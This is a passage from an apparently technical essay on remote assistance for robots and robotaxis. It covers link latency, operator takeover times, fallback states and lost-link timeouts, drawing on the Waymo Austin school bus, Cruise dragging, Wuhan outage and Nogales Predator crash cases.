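Using two mobile carriers is the best remedy for the slow cases. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues calculated what would happen if a vehicle sent every packet over both and used whichever copy arrived first. In the city, 1 packet in 10,000 took longer than 476 milliseconds on one operator and 334 milliseconds on the other. Using both cut that figure to 156 milliseconds. They combined recorded measurements instead of running the system live, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously. In the forest, even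 with both carriers, more than 1 per cent of packets took over 500 milliseconds or got lost on the way to the server. Pairing operator A with Starlink brought that below 1 per cent.

Sending everything twice, once over each carrier, requires a second modem and doubles the data. The system uses whichever copy arrives, so the weaker carrier doesn't limit picture quality. But that carrier is a full backup only if it can carry the whole stream, so raising picture quality beyond its capacity reduces the protection. Switching between carriers avoids the duplication, and in one example from Minneapolis it kept the delay under 100 milliseconds for most frames. The picture may still freeze briefly before the system detects that it should switch.

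Higher-level commands reduce the need for a fast link. An operator who only chooses a path or an object can work from a sharp still picture and a short clip. But the operator then sees less of how the scene is changing, and may not notice a person approaching from outside the picture. The robot should therefore send a fresh picture before it acts on the operator's choice, and check the path again as it moves.

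## Handing over to an operator who has not been watching

Even over a perfect link, an operator who accepts a help request at first knows almost nothing about the scene, whereas a driver who takes back control of a partly automated car has at least been sitting in it. Waymo's remote operators wait in a shared pool, and according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, an exchange typically lasts only seconds before the operator is free to help a different car. Tesla's operators likewise connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request.

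### What the operator has to work out

The standard account of situational awareness, which Mica Endsley set out in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. A mistake at one level carries into the next, so an operator who hasn't seen a child can't predict where the child will go. The table applies the levels to a home robot that has stopped in a kitchen and asked for help.

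| Level | What the operator should know | What the operator may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | There is a pan on the hob and a child by the table | Depth, sound, motion, touch and anything outside the picture |
| Understand | The pan is hot, and the robot was taking it off the heat | The minutes before the call |
| Project | The child will reach the hob in about three seconds | Speed and direction, and the robot's next movement |

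At the first level, a flat picture makes it hard to judge whether the robot's hand is in front of a glass or beside it. Without sound, the operator misses a siren, a running tap or someone shouting "stop". Someone sitting in a car feels a wheel slip or drop off a kerb, and someone holding a plate feels it start to slide, but a remote operator can't feel either unless the robot measures the movement and transmits it. The Tesla operator who hit the tree stump in Houston probably went wrong at this level, by not noticing the stump.

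Operators who have just taken over are less likely to notice that they missed earlier events, because nothing on the screen looks incomplete. Suppose a robot is waiting outside a closed bathroom door. The live picture doesn't show that someone went in a minute ago, or that the robot has already tried the handle twice.

To project what will happen next, an operator needs to see the scene at two or more moments, because a still picture shows where a person is but not how fast they are moving. The operator also needs to know the robot's plan. Zoox gives its operators a tool that shows what the car's sensors pick up, including sound, and what the car plans to do. This provides some of the information missing at each level.

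Waymo's operators get live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D graphic of what the car perceives (*Fleet response*, 2024). The graphic restores some of the depth missing from the camera pictures, but it also reproduces the software's mistakes. If the software has failed to detect a glass door, the graphic will show an open passage. Operators should check the graphic against the camera pictures before they approve a movement, especially if the robot has stopped because its perception is in doubt.

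### How long a takeover takes

The best-known evidence on takeovers comes from drivers inside the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of cars that could at least steer and control their speed at the same time. Takeover time runs from a request or a critical event until the driver responds. The paper compared mean takeover times between conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and fitted a model that combined both approaches. The means averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from under 1 second to almost 20.

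Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came with a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been using a handheld device or doing another visual task. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

A faster takeover isn't necessarily a better one, though. Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in their systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, that in the same meta-analysis, drivers given more time to resume control (a longer "time budget") generally took longer and performed better. People use the extra time to look around. A company that times its operators in staged emergencies may therefore record short times from people who haven't yet understood the scene.

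In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when they felt ready, with no emergency to hurry them. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and the median rose from about 4.5 seconds to 6 when they had been reading. Some of the slow drivers could surely have responded sooner, so these times show how long people choose to take. That is the more relevant figure for an operator helping a robot that has already stopped safely.

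All these times end when the driver first responds, but regaining good control takes longer. Martens and Zhang stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that the meta-analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their lane position.

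An operator with direct control could easily finish moving a stuck car before reaching steady control, since a car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph covers about 155 metres in 35 seconds. The simulator drivers were going much faster, so the exact figure probably doesn't carry over to slow manoeuvres. The delay is still a good reason to let operators begin with a few slow movements in open space, such as lifting a robot's hand clear of the dishes before reaching for one.

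Averages also hide the slow cases. Martens and Zhang note that because the meta-analysis used means, individual drivers could have taken much longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the standard deviation were highly correlated, so conditions with a slow average also tend to have a wide spread. Suppose operators need 10 seconds on average to give a sound answer, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for times with a long slow tail:

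$$t_{99}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\;e^{2.33\sqrt{\ln(1+c^2)}}$$

Here $m$ is the mean, $c$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and $t_{99}$ is the time that 1 answer in 100 exceeds. The median is about 9 seconds, but $t_{99}$ is 27 seconds. With the example fleet's 100 requests an hour, about one answer an hour would take longer than 27 seconds, not counting any wait for a free operator. If a worse display doubled both the mean and the standard deviation, $t_{99}$ would rise to 54 seconds.

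Remote operators will probably do no better than drivers in the car in the same situation. Those drivers can already see the road in depth, hear the traffic and feel the car move, and they know where they were going. Remote operators expect requests all day, which may speed up their first response without improving their understanding of the situation. Waymo's published average of "a matter of seconds" from request to answer fits the in-car figures, but it doesn't show how long the slow cases take or how often a quick answer is wrong.

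### The school bus in Austin

A quick answer can be wrong even when the car has stopped safely and there is no emergency. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of such a case.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. It had stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms (the folding stop signs on the driver's side) out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound left-turn lane and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

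An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

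The Waymo car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and nobody crashed.

**The question** may have contributed to the mistake. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it is some other kind of bus, that the lights are off, or that the operator can't see any lights, and the car could not tell which was meant. The wording also doesn't warn that "No" will send the car past the bus. Such a warning might have made the operator look for longer.

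The view may have been poor. The three westbound vehicles passed between the car and the bus and could have briefly hidden part of the bus. A single video frame can also catch a flashing light while it is off. But stop arms stay out between flashes, so a clear view of them should have settled the question.

Waymo's usual delay of 150 milliseconds is too short to explain the operator's answer, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises the possibility of a slow connection. For a delay to explain it, the operator must have seen a picture from before the bus put out its signals. That was probably many seconds earlier, since four vehicles passed between the Waymo car's stop and the answer. The office also asks whether the operator had a US driver's licence. It seems likely that the operator did, because the office's inquiry found that the Waymo operators without one work abroad.

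The other vehicles may have made the road look open, if the operator saw them. Suppose the operator starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the bus's signals are active, and believes that one driver in four would pass the bus if they were and every driver would if they weren't. If four drivers decided independently, seeing them all pass should lower the operator's estimate to 0.4 per cent. If three of them simply followed the first, it should fall only to 20 per cent. People easily mistake a line of cars for several independent decisions.

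The vehicles were even weaker evidence in Austin, where the school district had reported thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

Waymo's working arrangements could also encourage hasty answers. The company measures its operators by correctness and handling time. According to its letter, cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. A request is therefore a poor sign of danger, and operators can't assume that their answer will decide what the car does, though in Austin it apparently did.

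### What investigators have not established

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, although the headline in School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, suggests that it has. Its account doesn't cover what the operator could see, how long the answer took, why the operator answered "No", or how much weight the car's software gave that answer against its own evidence. Until investigators settle these points, nobody can fairly divide the blame between the operator and the system.

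An earlier software fault makes the case harder to interpret. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off too soon because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, so the January event came after the repair. The NTSB has not said whether any remaining part of the fault played a role.

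The problem continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added an event on 25 March 2026 to its investigation. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

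These later events suggest that asking operators better questions would not be enough, because the cars' own handling of school buses is also in doubt. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026. Koopman also notes that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that the company refused.

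### Giving the operator the missing minutes

Waymo's operators can already rewind the camera feeds, but an operator in a hurry may not think to do so. A clip sent with the help request could play automatically. For a flashing light, even two or three seconds of video are much better than a still. The clip should run beside the live picture so that the operator doesn't miss a person who walks up while it plays.

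Ten seconds of replay at double speed takes 5 seconds to watch. For the example fleet's 100 requests an hour, that adds about 8 minutes to the 300 minutes of operator time. Waymo's description of its rewind function includes no test results, so the benefit is reasonable to expect but hasn't been measured.

The robot should also give its reason for asking. "Stopped for flashing red lights, now unsure whether they are still on" gives the operator much more information than a question alone. A home robot might send "grip slipped twice on this handle".

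The robot's stated reason for requesting help can, however, steer the operator towards the robot's interpretation. If the software has mistaken a reflection for a flashing light, the operator may see a flashing light too. When a wrong answer could hurt someone, it would be better to ask the operator what they see before showing them the robot's reason. If the two interpretations differ, the robot should stay where it is while someone looks again.

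### Asking a better question

In Austin, it would have been safer to ask the operator two questions, "What are the red lights doing?" and "Where is the stop arm?" The operator could choose "flashing", "off" or "cannot tell" for the lights, and "out", "folded" or "cannot tell" for the arm. The car would move only if the operator chose both "off" and "folded", so a muddled or incomplete answer would leave it waiting.

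Small changes in wording can affect what people report. In *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975), Loftus and Zanni showed people a film of a car accident, then asked some whether they had seen "the" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "a" broken headlight. Those asked about "the" headlight were more likely to report one that wasn't there and less likely to say they didn't know. Operators look at live video rather than answering from memory, but the result is still a good reason to avoid questions that presuppose an answer.

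A "cannot tell" button helps only if operators feel free to use it. If the company counts pressing it as a failure or a slow response, they will guess. The robot must also respond usefully, such as by waiting, turning a camera or calling a second person. Operators could overuse the button to avoid hard decisions. Mixing in recorded scenes with known answers would show whether they use it when the view really is unclear.

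Waymo could also use recordings to find out which wording is better. It already trains operators with playback of real events, so it could show them the same scenes with different questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 2,300 independent answers to each version. At 10 seconds per answer, the whole test would take about 13 hours of operator time, which is very little for a fleet of thousands of cars.

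Sometimes the car should wait rather than ask the operator. The car in Austin had already stopped, and waiting for the bus to fold its stop arms would only have delayed it. But a car that never asks could block the lane indefinitely if it mistakes a parked bus for one loading children. Having the car wait for a set period before it first asks would solve most of this problem, because a bus that is picking up children will usually leave by itself.

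### Checking dangerous answers

Some of an operator's answers, such as "the signals are off" or "nobody is behind the door", release a robot from a stop that protects someone. A second operator should check the scene in these cases without seeing the first answer. Breast-screening programmes in many European countries similarly have two radiologists read each mammogram.

The gain depends on whether the two operators make mistakes independently. If they do, the formula for checking one operator's answer extends to two, where $p$ is now the car's own probability that the signals are active and $e$ is each operator's error rate:

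$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{two "off" answers})=\frac{pe^2}{pe^2+(1-p)(1-e)^2}$$

With $p$ at 90 per cent and $e$ at 2 per cent, there is still a 16 per cent chance that the signals are active after one operator answers "off". If a second operator also answers "off", the chance falls to 0.4 per cent, provided the two operators' errors are independent. If the second operator also misses active signals in half the cases where the first does, perhaps because a van blocks the same camera, the chance is about 9 per cent. The second operator should therefore get a different camera angle or a later clip where possible.

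A source of information that doesn't rely on cameras would be even better. School Bus Fleet describes HAAS Alert's transponder system, which warns approaching drivers about stopped school buses. If robotaxis received the same warning, a car could block any command to move while the warning was on. The lack of a warning would be only weak evidence that no school bus had stopped nearby, since many buses wouldn't have the equipment.

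Second readings need not take much staff time. If 5 of the example fleet's 100 hourly requests involve dangerous answers and each second reading takes 30 seconds, they add two and a half minutes of work per hour. The wait for a second operator matters more, so this method suits robots that can safely stay where they are.

### Handing control back

Returning control to the software can also go wrong. Suppose a home robot stops because it can't pick up a glass. An operator takes direct control, closes the robot's fingers around the glass and returns control. If the software resumes its old plan, which begins by opening the hand, the robot drops the glass.

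The robot therefore needs to examine the scene again before it resumes. It should show the operator what it will do next and its current estimate of what it is holding. Once the operator confirms, the software takes control and the screen shows the change. Until then the robot holds its position and its grip. Airline pilots use a similar spoken routine, in which one pilot hands over the controls, the other acknowledges taking them and the first confirms. This prevents both pilots from flying at once or, more dangerously, each thinking the other is flying.

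After that, the operator should watch the robot's first movement. Wolf and colleagues include this step in their takeover process, but Waymo's letter describes operators returning to the pool once they have given advice and the car proceeds. An operator who watched the car set off towards the Austin bus might have noticed the stop arms, though someone already convinced that the signals were off could easily have missed them again. Watching helps only if the operator has a stop command that takes effect in time.

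Watching for ten seconds after each request would add about 17 minutes of operator time an hour for the example fleet. The replay and the second readings would bring the increase to about 27 minutes an hour, or 9 per cent.

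## Making the robot safe while it waits or after the link is lost

A robot that has asked for help may wait some time for an operator, so it needs a minimal-risk state it can reach by itself. If the link fails, it may have to stay in that state until someone arrives in person. The term "minimal-risk" is a little misleading, because another available state may be safer. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

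### Choosing the state

| What the robot does | Where it works well | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in place | A wheeled robot in an open, quiet space | On rails, in an ambulance's path, or with someone's hand in its grip |
| Pulls aside | A car that can still see and steer | After a collision, if someone may be under it |
| Finishes the motion | A foot already in the air, or a pot just above the worktop | Someone has moved into the way |
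| Puts the load down | A heavy or hot object with a clear surface nearby | A child can reach the surface |
| Sits or kneels | A two-legged robot on a clear, level floor | On stairs, or with a person or pet close behind |
| Retreats | A robot blocking a corridor or fire exit | It can't see behind itself |

Stopping in place is a common default because it requires the least from a robot that may have lost its sensors or its plan. But a two-legged robot falls when it loses power, so it should sit down while its motors still work.

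Many industrial arms have brakes that lock when the power goes, which keeps the arm from sagging. But if the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, the hand stays pinned. The arm needs to back off a few centimetres before it stops, or a person nearby needs a way to release the brakes. Grippers involve a similar conflict. One that opens when it loses power frees a trapped finger but drops a pan, while one that stays closed keeps hold of either.

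A stopped car can endanger people far away by blocking an ambulance. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new rules on this. Manufacturers must explain how their vehicles reach a minimal-risk state, and how they come to a controlled stop if the driving software can't get them there. They must also report every time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it. The report must include how long the vehicle stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rails, and whether other vehicles from the same company got stuck at the same time. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

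### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then injured her further while trying to reach a minimal-risk state. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times in the table are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact.

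| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The car's response depended on where its software located the impact. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have stayed where it was, but the software classified this one as a side impact, which called for pulling over. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg. The car could have stayed where it was even after a side impact because it was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing that.

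Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never recognised them as part of a person under the car. The dragging ended when a check on the wheels detected that one was turning at a different speed from the others. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

What remote staff saw is less certain. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second video of the collision to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. According to Koopman's reconstruction, staff connected to the car within 5 seconds, while it was still moving. In notes from Cruise's interviews, one operator reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, while another reported seeing the car already pulling over.

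Other evidence suggests that remote staff connected later. Luu's notes on the investigation transcribe a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer passed on a report that the car had moved one or two car lengths before they connected. Quinn Emanuel did not speak to either operator because one declined and the other did not reply.

On either account, the operators were too late to prevent the dragging, which began 1.83 seconds after the impact. Even an operator who connected at 5 seconds would have had less than 4 seconds to understand a delayed picture and stop the car. The operators' knowledge also didn't reach the right people. Cruise's incident team at first rated the event a minor collision, and the first company-wide message about the dragging came from an engineer more than six hours later.

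The car had been stationary for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks traffic, and suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi blockages may have influenced Cruise's design. The argument for waiting is easy to put in numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm of moving if they are, and $C$ the cost of staying where it is. The car should move only if

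$$pH<C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p<\frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then move only if the chance that a person is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it can't identify doesn't have nearly enough evidence to put the chance that low.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driving software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so the company could easily have missed the problem in ordinary driving. Cruise's supervised test cars received the update, but there is no record of how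 it would have performed in a driverless service. After the recall, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation. Cruise had ceased operations by then.

### What the robot does when the link drops

A robot can't detect a lost link from silence alone, because the operator may have nothing to send. Engineers use a heartbeat, a short message that each end sends at regular intervals, such as ten times a second. Each message carries a sequence number and the time it was sent, so the robot can distinguish delayed messages from new ones. Each new heartbeat resets a timer. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost. The operator's computer needs a timer too, because otherwise the operator may keep steering by a frozen picture.

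The heartbeat should come from the program the operator is using, because one sent by the network equipment will continue after that program has crashed. Neither heartbeat can show that a person is still at the desk. Under direct control, the operator should therefore have to keep a switch pressed, so that the robot stops if they faint or walk away.

What the robot should do next depends on how much it needed the operator. Under direct control, it has just lost whoever was moving it and should stop following the last command almost at once. Under remote assistance, the robot's own software is still in control, so it can usually finish a simple task and then decline new ones until the link returns. (A remotely piloted aircraft can't stop and wait, so it needs a flight plan for a lost link.)

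Between normal work and a full stop there is room for a degraded mode, in which the robot does less or moves more slowly. Cruise ranked its cars' faults on five levels:

1. The car works normally until the end of the day.
2. It finishes its trip under stricter limits and returns for repair.
3. It pulls over at the side of the road.
4. It slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections.
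5. It stops quickly in its lane.

This sensibly matches the response to what the car can still do, but it needs a separate rule for collisions, because a fully working car may have a person underneath it.

### Short and long timeouts

A short timeout limits how far the robot moves without supervision. A long one avoids reacting to interruptions that would have ended by themselves. Suppose each robot in the example fleet loses its link twice an hour, and the interruptions last 1 second on average and follow an exponential distribution. With a timeout of $T$ seconds, the number of lost-link responses per hour across the 1,000 robots is

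$$N(T)=1{,}000\times2\times e^{-T}$$

| Timeout | Distance a humanoid walks first, at 1.4 metres per second | Lost-link responses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.7 m | 1,213 |
| 2 seconds | 2.8 m | 271 |
| 5 seconds | 7 m | 13 |
| 10 seconds | 14 m | Fewer than 1 |

With a half-second timeout, the fleet would have 12 times as many lost-link responses as real task failures. If the robots sat down on the floor each time, they would be a nuisance and somebody would eventually trip over one. With a 10-second timeout, a robot could walk through most homes before reacting. Real networks also have more long interruptions than this simple model allows for, such as the half-minute episodes that Fezeu and colleagues recorded in Minneapolis.

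The robot needs several timeouts. A short one should trigger something mild and easy to undo, such as slowing down or pausing. Longer ones can trigger responses that take time to reverse or carry their own risks, such as putting down a load, sitting down or leaving the room.

### Who may restart the robot

When the link returns, the robot should stay still until someone restarts it, because the scene may have changed and commands from before the interruption may still be waiting in the network. It should delete those commands and send a fresh picture before the restart. A brief pause under remote assistance can be an exception, since the robot's software was in control all along and can check the scene itself.

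In general, anyone nearby should be able to stop a robot, but very few people should be able to restart it. After a fall, a spill or contact with a person, whoever restarts the robot must be able to see all of it and the floor around it. If the cameras can't show that, someone on the spot has to look. Emergency crews also need a way to hold the robot still that no operator or timer can override. At the Cruise scene, crews used the car's voice link to ask remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the woman.

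### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

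Police described a "system failure" and said that the cause was still under investigation. Their notice, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), called the system failure a preliminary judgement. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause or what it had changed.

Many reports attribute the Wuhan robotaxi outage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought this more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars had stopped at once. Lu Guanggu, a stranded passenger, heard an automated message in the car about a "network issue". TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suspected either a cloud communication problem or a weakness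 in the algorithms. A July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the cloud fault as established but cites no investigation. The cloud explanation is plausible and consistent with the message in Lu's car, but no official finding confirms it.

If the theory is right, the cars treated the link as essential even though they could have driven to the roadside without it. Lu's car left the main carriageway after the in-car emergency call system responded, so at least one of the stopped cars could still move. But if the driving software was at fault, pulling over might have been dangerous or impossible.

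Stopping in the lane may be acceptable for one car with a rare fault. It is much worse in a correlated failure, when one cause leaves many robots needing help at once, because a hundred stopped cars can jam a city's ring roads while they all wait for an operator. If the link is down, no operator can reach them. According to the July column, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June would require automated vehicles to respond safely on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement is right whatever happened in Wuhan.

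The outage also affected other companies. China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, as S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports. *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said companies could not add vehicles, start new pilot programmes or enter new cities. By 23 July the authorities were granting permits again, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go resumed service in some outer districts of Wuhan in August.

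### Running out of power while waiting

A minimal-risk state also has to last until help arrives. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco. According to Waymo's account in The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), some cars drove off once traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and crews had to tow them. It is unclear how many ran out of charge. KQED (2026) counts more than 30 Waymos stuck in the parking area for the show, whether or not their batteries were flat.

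Unlike a car, a humanoid can fall over when its battery runs out. The time it can wait is the energy it has left divided by the power it uses. As an invented example, a robot with 80 watt-hours left could stand for 24 minutes if standing takes 200 watts, or sit for 4 hours if sitting takes 20 watts. A waiting humanoid should therefore sit down early, and it should always keep enough charge to do so.

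### An example: a hot pan

1X avoids this problem by not letting NEO pick up hot things. Suppose another company does let its home humanoid pick them up, and an operator is using direct control to move a pan of hot oil from the hob to a heatproof mat on the worktop. A child is at home. The times in the procedure below are invented, and a company would have to test them on its own robot.

1. **Before lifting.** The robot checks that the hob is off, that both the hob and the mat are clear, that nobody is in the way, and that it has enough charge to stand for 15 minutes. If any check fails, it leaves the pan where it is.
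2. **After 0.3 seconds without a heartbeat.** It stops following the operator's last command. It slows the pan over about half a second, since an abrupt stop could spill the oil, and keeps its balance and its grip.
3. **After 2 seconds.** The robot's own software takes control. It warns aloud that the pan is hot, and looks for people nearby.
4. **After 5 seconds.** If the way is clear, it moves the pan slowly to the hob or the mat, whichever is easier to reach safely. It opens its hand only when its sensors show that the surface is carrying the weight.
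5. **Once the pan is down.** It steps back and sits where it blocks neither the cooker nor the door, with a camera on the pan.
6. **After 60 seconds.** It declares the link lost for good and alerts the owner and the control centre over a second connection, such as a mobile network. The message includes where the pan is, and whether it is still in the robot's hand.
7. **When the link returns.** It deletes all old commands and sends live pictures. An operator checks the pan, the child and the robot's position before restarting it. If oil has spilled or the robot has touched anyone, an adult in the room has to check first.

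In the simple model above, fewer than 1 per cent of interruptions last 5 seconds or more, so the robot would rarely need to move the pan without the operator. Holding the pan still for 5 seconds does little harm if nobody is close. If the child approaches, the robot should stop walking, keep the pan over the worktop and turn so that its body is between the child and the pan. Putting the pan on the floor is a last resort, because the child could reach it there.

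The procedure depends on the robot keeping its power. If the main battery fails, the robot may collapse with the oil in its hand before any of these steps can help. A company that can't provide backup power for balance and grip should follow 1X and bar its robot from carrying hot pans.

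## Checking the design against remotely piloted aircraft

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft have dealt with lost links, frozen screens and shift changes for decades, and official investigators have published detailed reports on some crashes. Their experience and these reports are a useful check on a fallback for ground robots. However, an aeroplane can't stop and wait, and it usually has far more empty space around it than a robot in a kitchen, so some methods that work for aircraft won't work for ground robots.

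### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt, although this type of aircraft has a 20-metre wingspan and can weigh 4.5 tonnes. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) uses recorded data and interviews to describe what happened.

A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying the aircraft from one of two nearly identical consoles at an army airfield. A Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever." On the pilot's console, the lever's forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, so the lever normally stayed there.

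About half an hour after the pilot took over at 3 a.m., the first console froze, and the pilot decided to transfer control to the second. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and the second console's levers to match the first's before the transfer. The pilot was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and left the second console's lever in the middle, which cut off the fuel.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
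| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The ground station loses all data and video |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. A technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. The technician then switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link routine, which was supposed to make it climb to a safe height. Without engine power, the aircraft kept sinking until it was too low for the ground station's radio to reach.

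The second console was working. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP about the crash, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. About two minutes passed between the warning and the loss of data. The pilot was already at the controls and had a working link, so the rescue failed because nobody understood the problem in time.

The warnings made it harder to understand what had gone wrong. Engine data did not appear on the second console's main display, because camera operators don't need it. An alarm sounded, but every fault used the same tone, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite link had dropped.

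The backups also failed together. With the engine off, the aircraft ran on its battery and saved power by shutting down equipment, including the backup satellite link and the transponder that gave air traffic controllers its height. The automatic ignition worked only if the satellite equipment was on, so one lever in the wrong position disabled the engine, the backup link and the automatic restart. A robot could have the same weakness if its balance control, second modem and warning speaker all run on one battery.

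The NTSB listed the skipped checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor CBP required to be in the room. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and had not completed the training module on airborne handovers. The NTSB also blamed poor maintenance and oversight. A log listed 16 lock-ups since December 2005. Two had occurred before take-off that day, and the technician had responded by swapping processor cards between the consoles. The NTSB pointed out that this may just move the fault to the backup.

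### Moving control between desks

This lesson also applies to ground robots. An operator may have to change desks because a headset has crashed, or hand a session to a colleague at the end of a shift. If the first operator's glove is closed so that the robot grips a glass, and the second operator's hand is open, simply transferring control makes the robot drop the glass.

A checklist is not enough, since the Nogales pilot had one at the console. In 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft flown by the US Coast Guard also stopped when the crew switched positions, though that crew restarted it. After Nogales, engineers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were set differently. This is a better safeguard because it still works when the operator is in a hurry.

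For arm and hand positions, the robot can instead respond only to movements made after the transfer. If $x(t)$ is the new operator's hand position and $t_0$ is the moment of transfer, the robot's commanded position is

$$u(t)=u(t_0)+x(t)-x(t_0)$$

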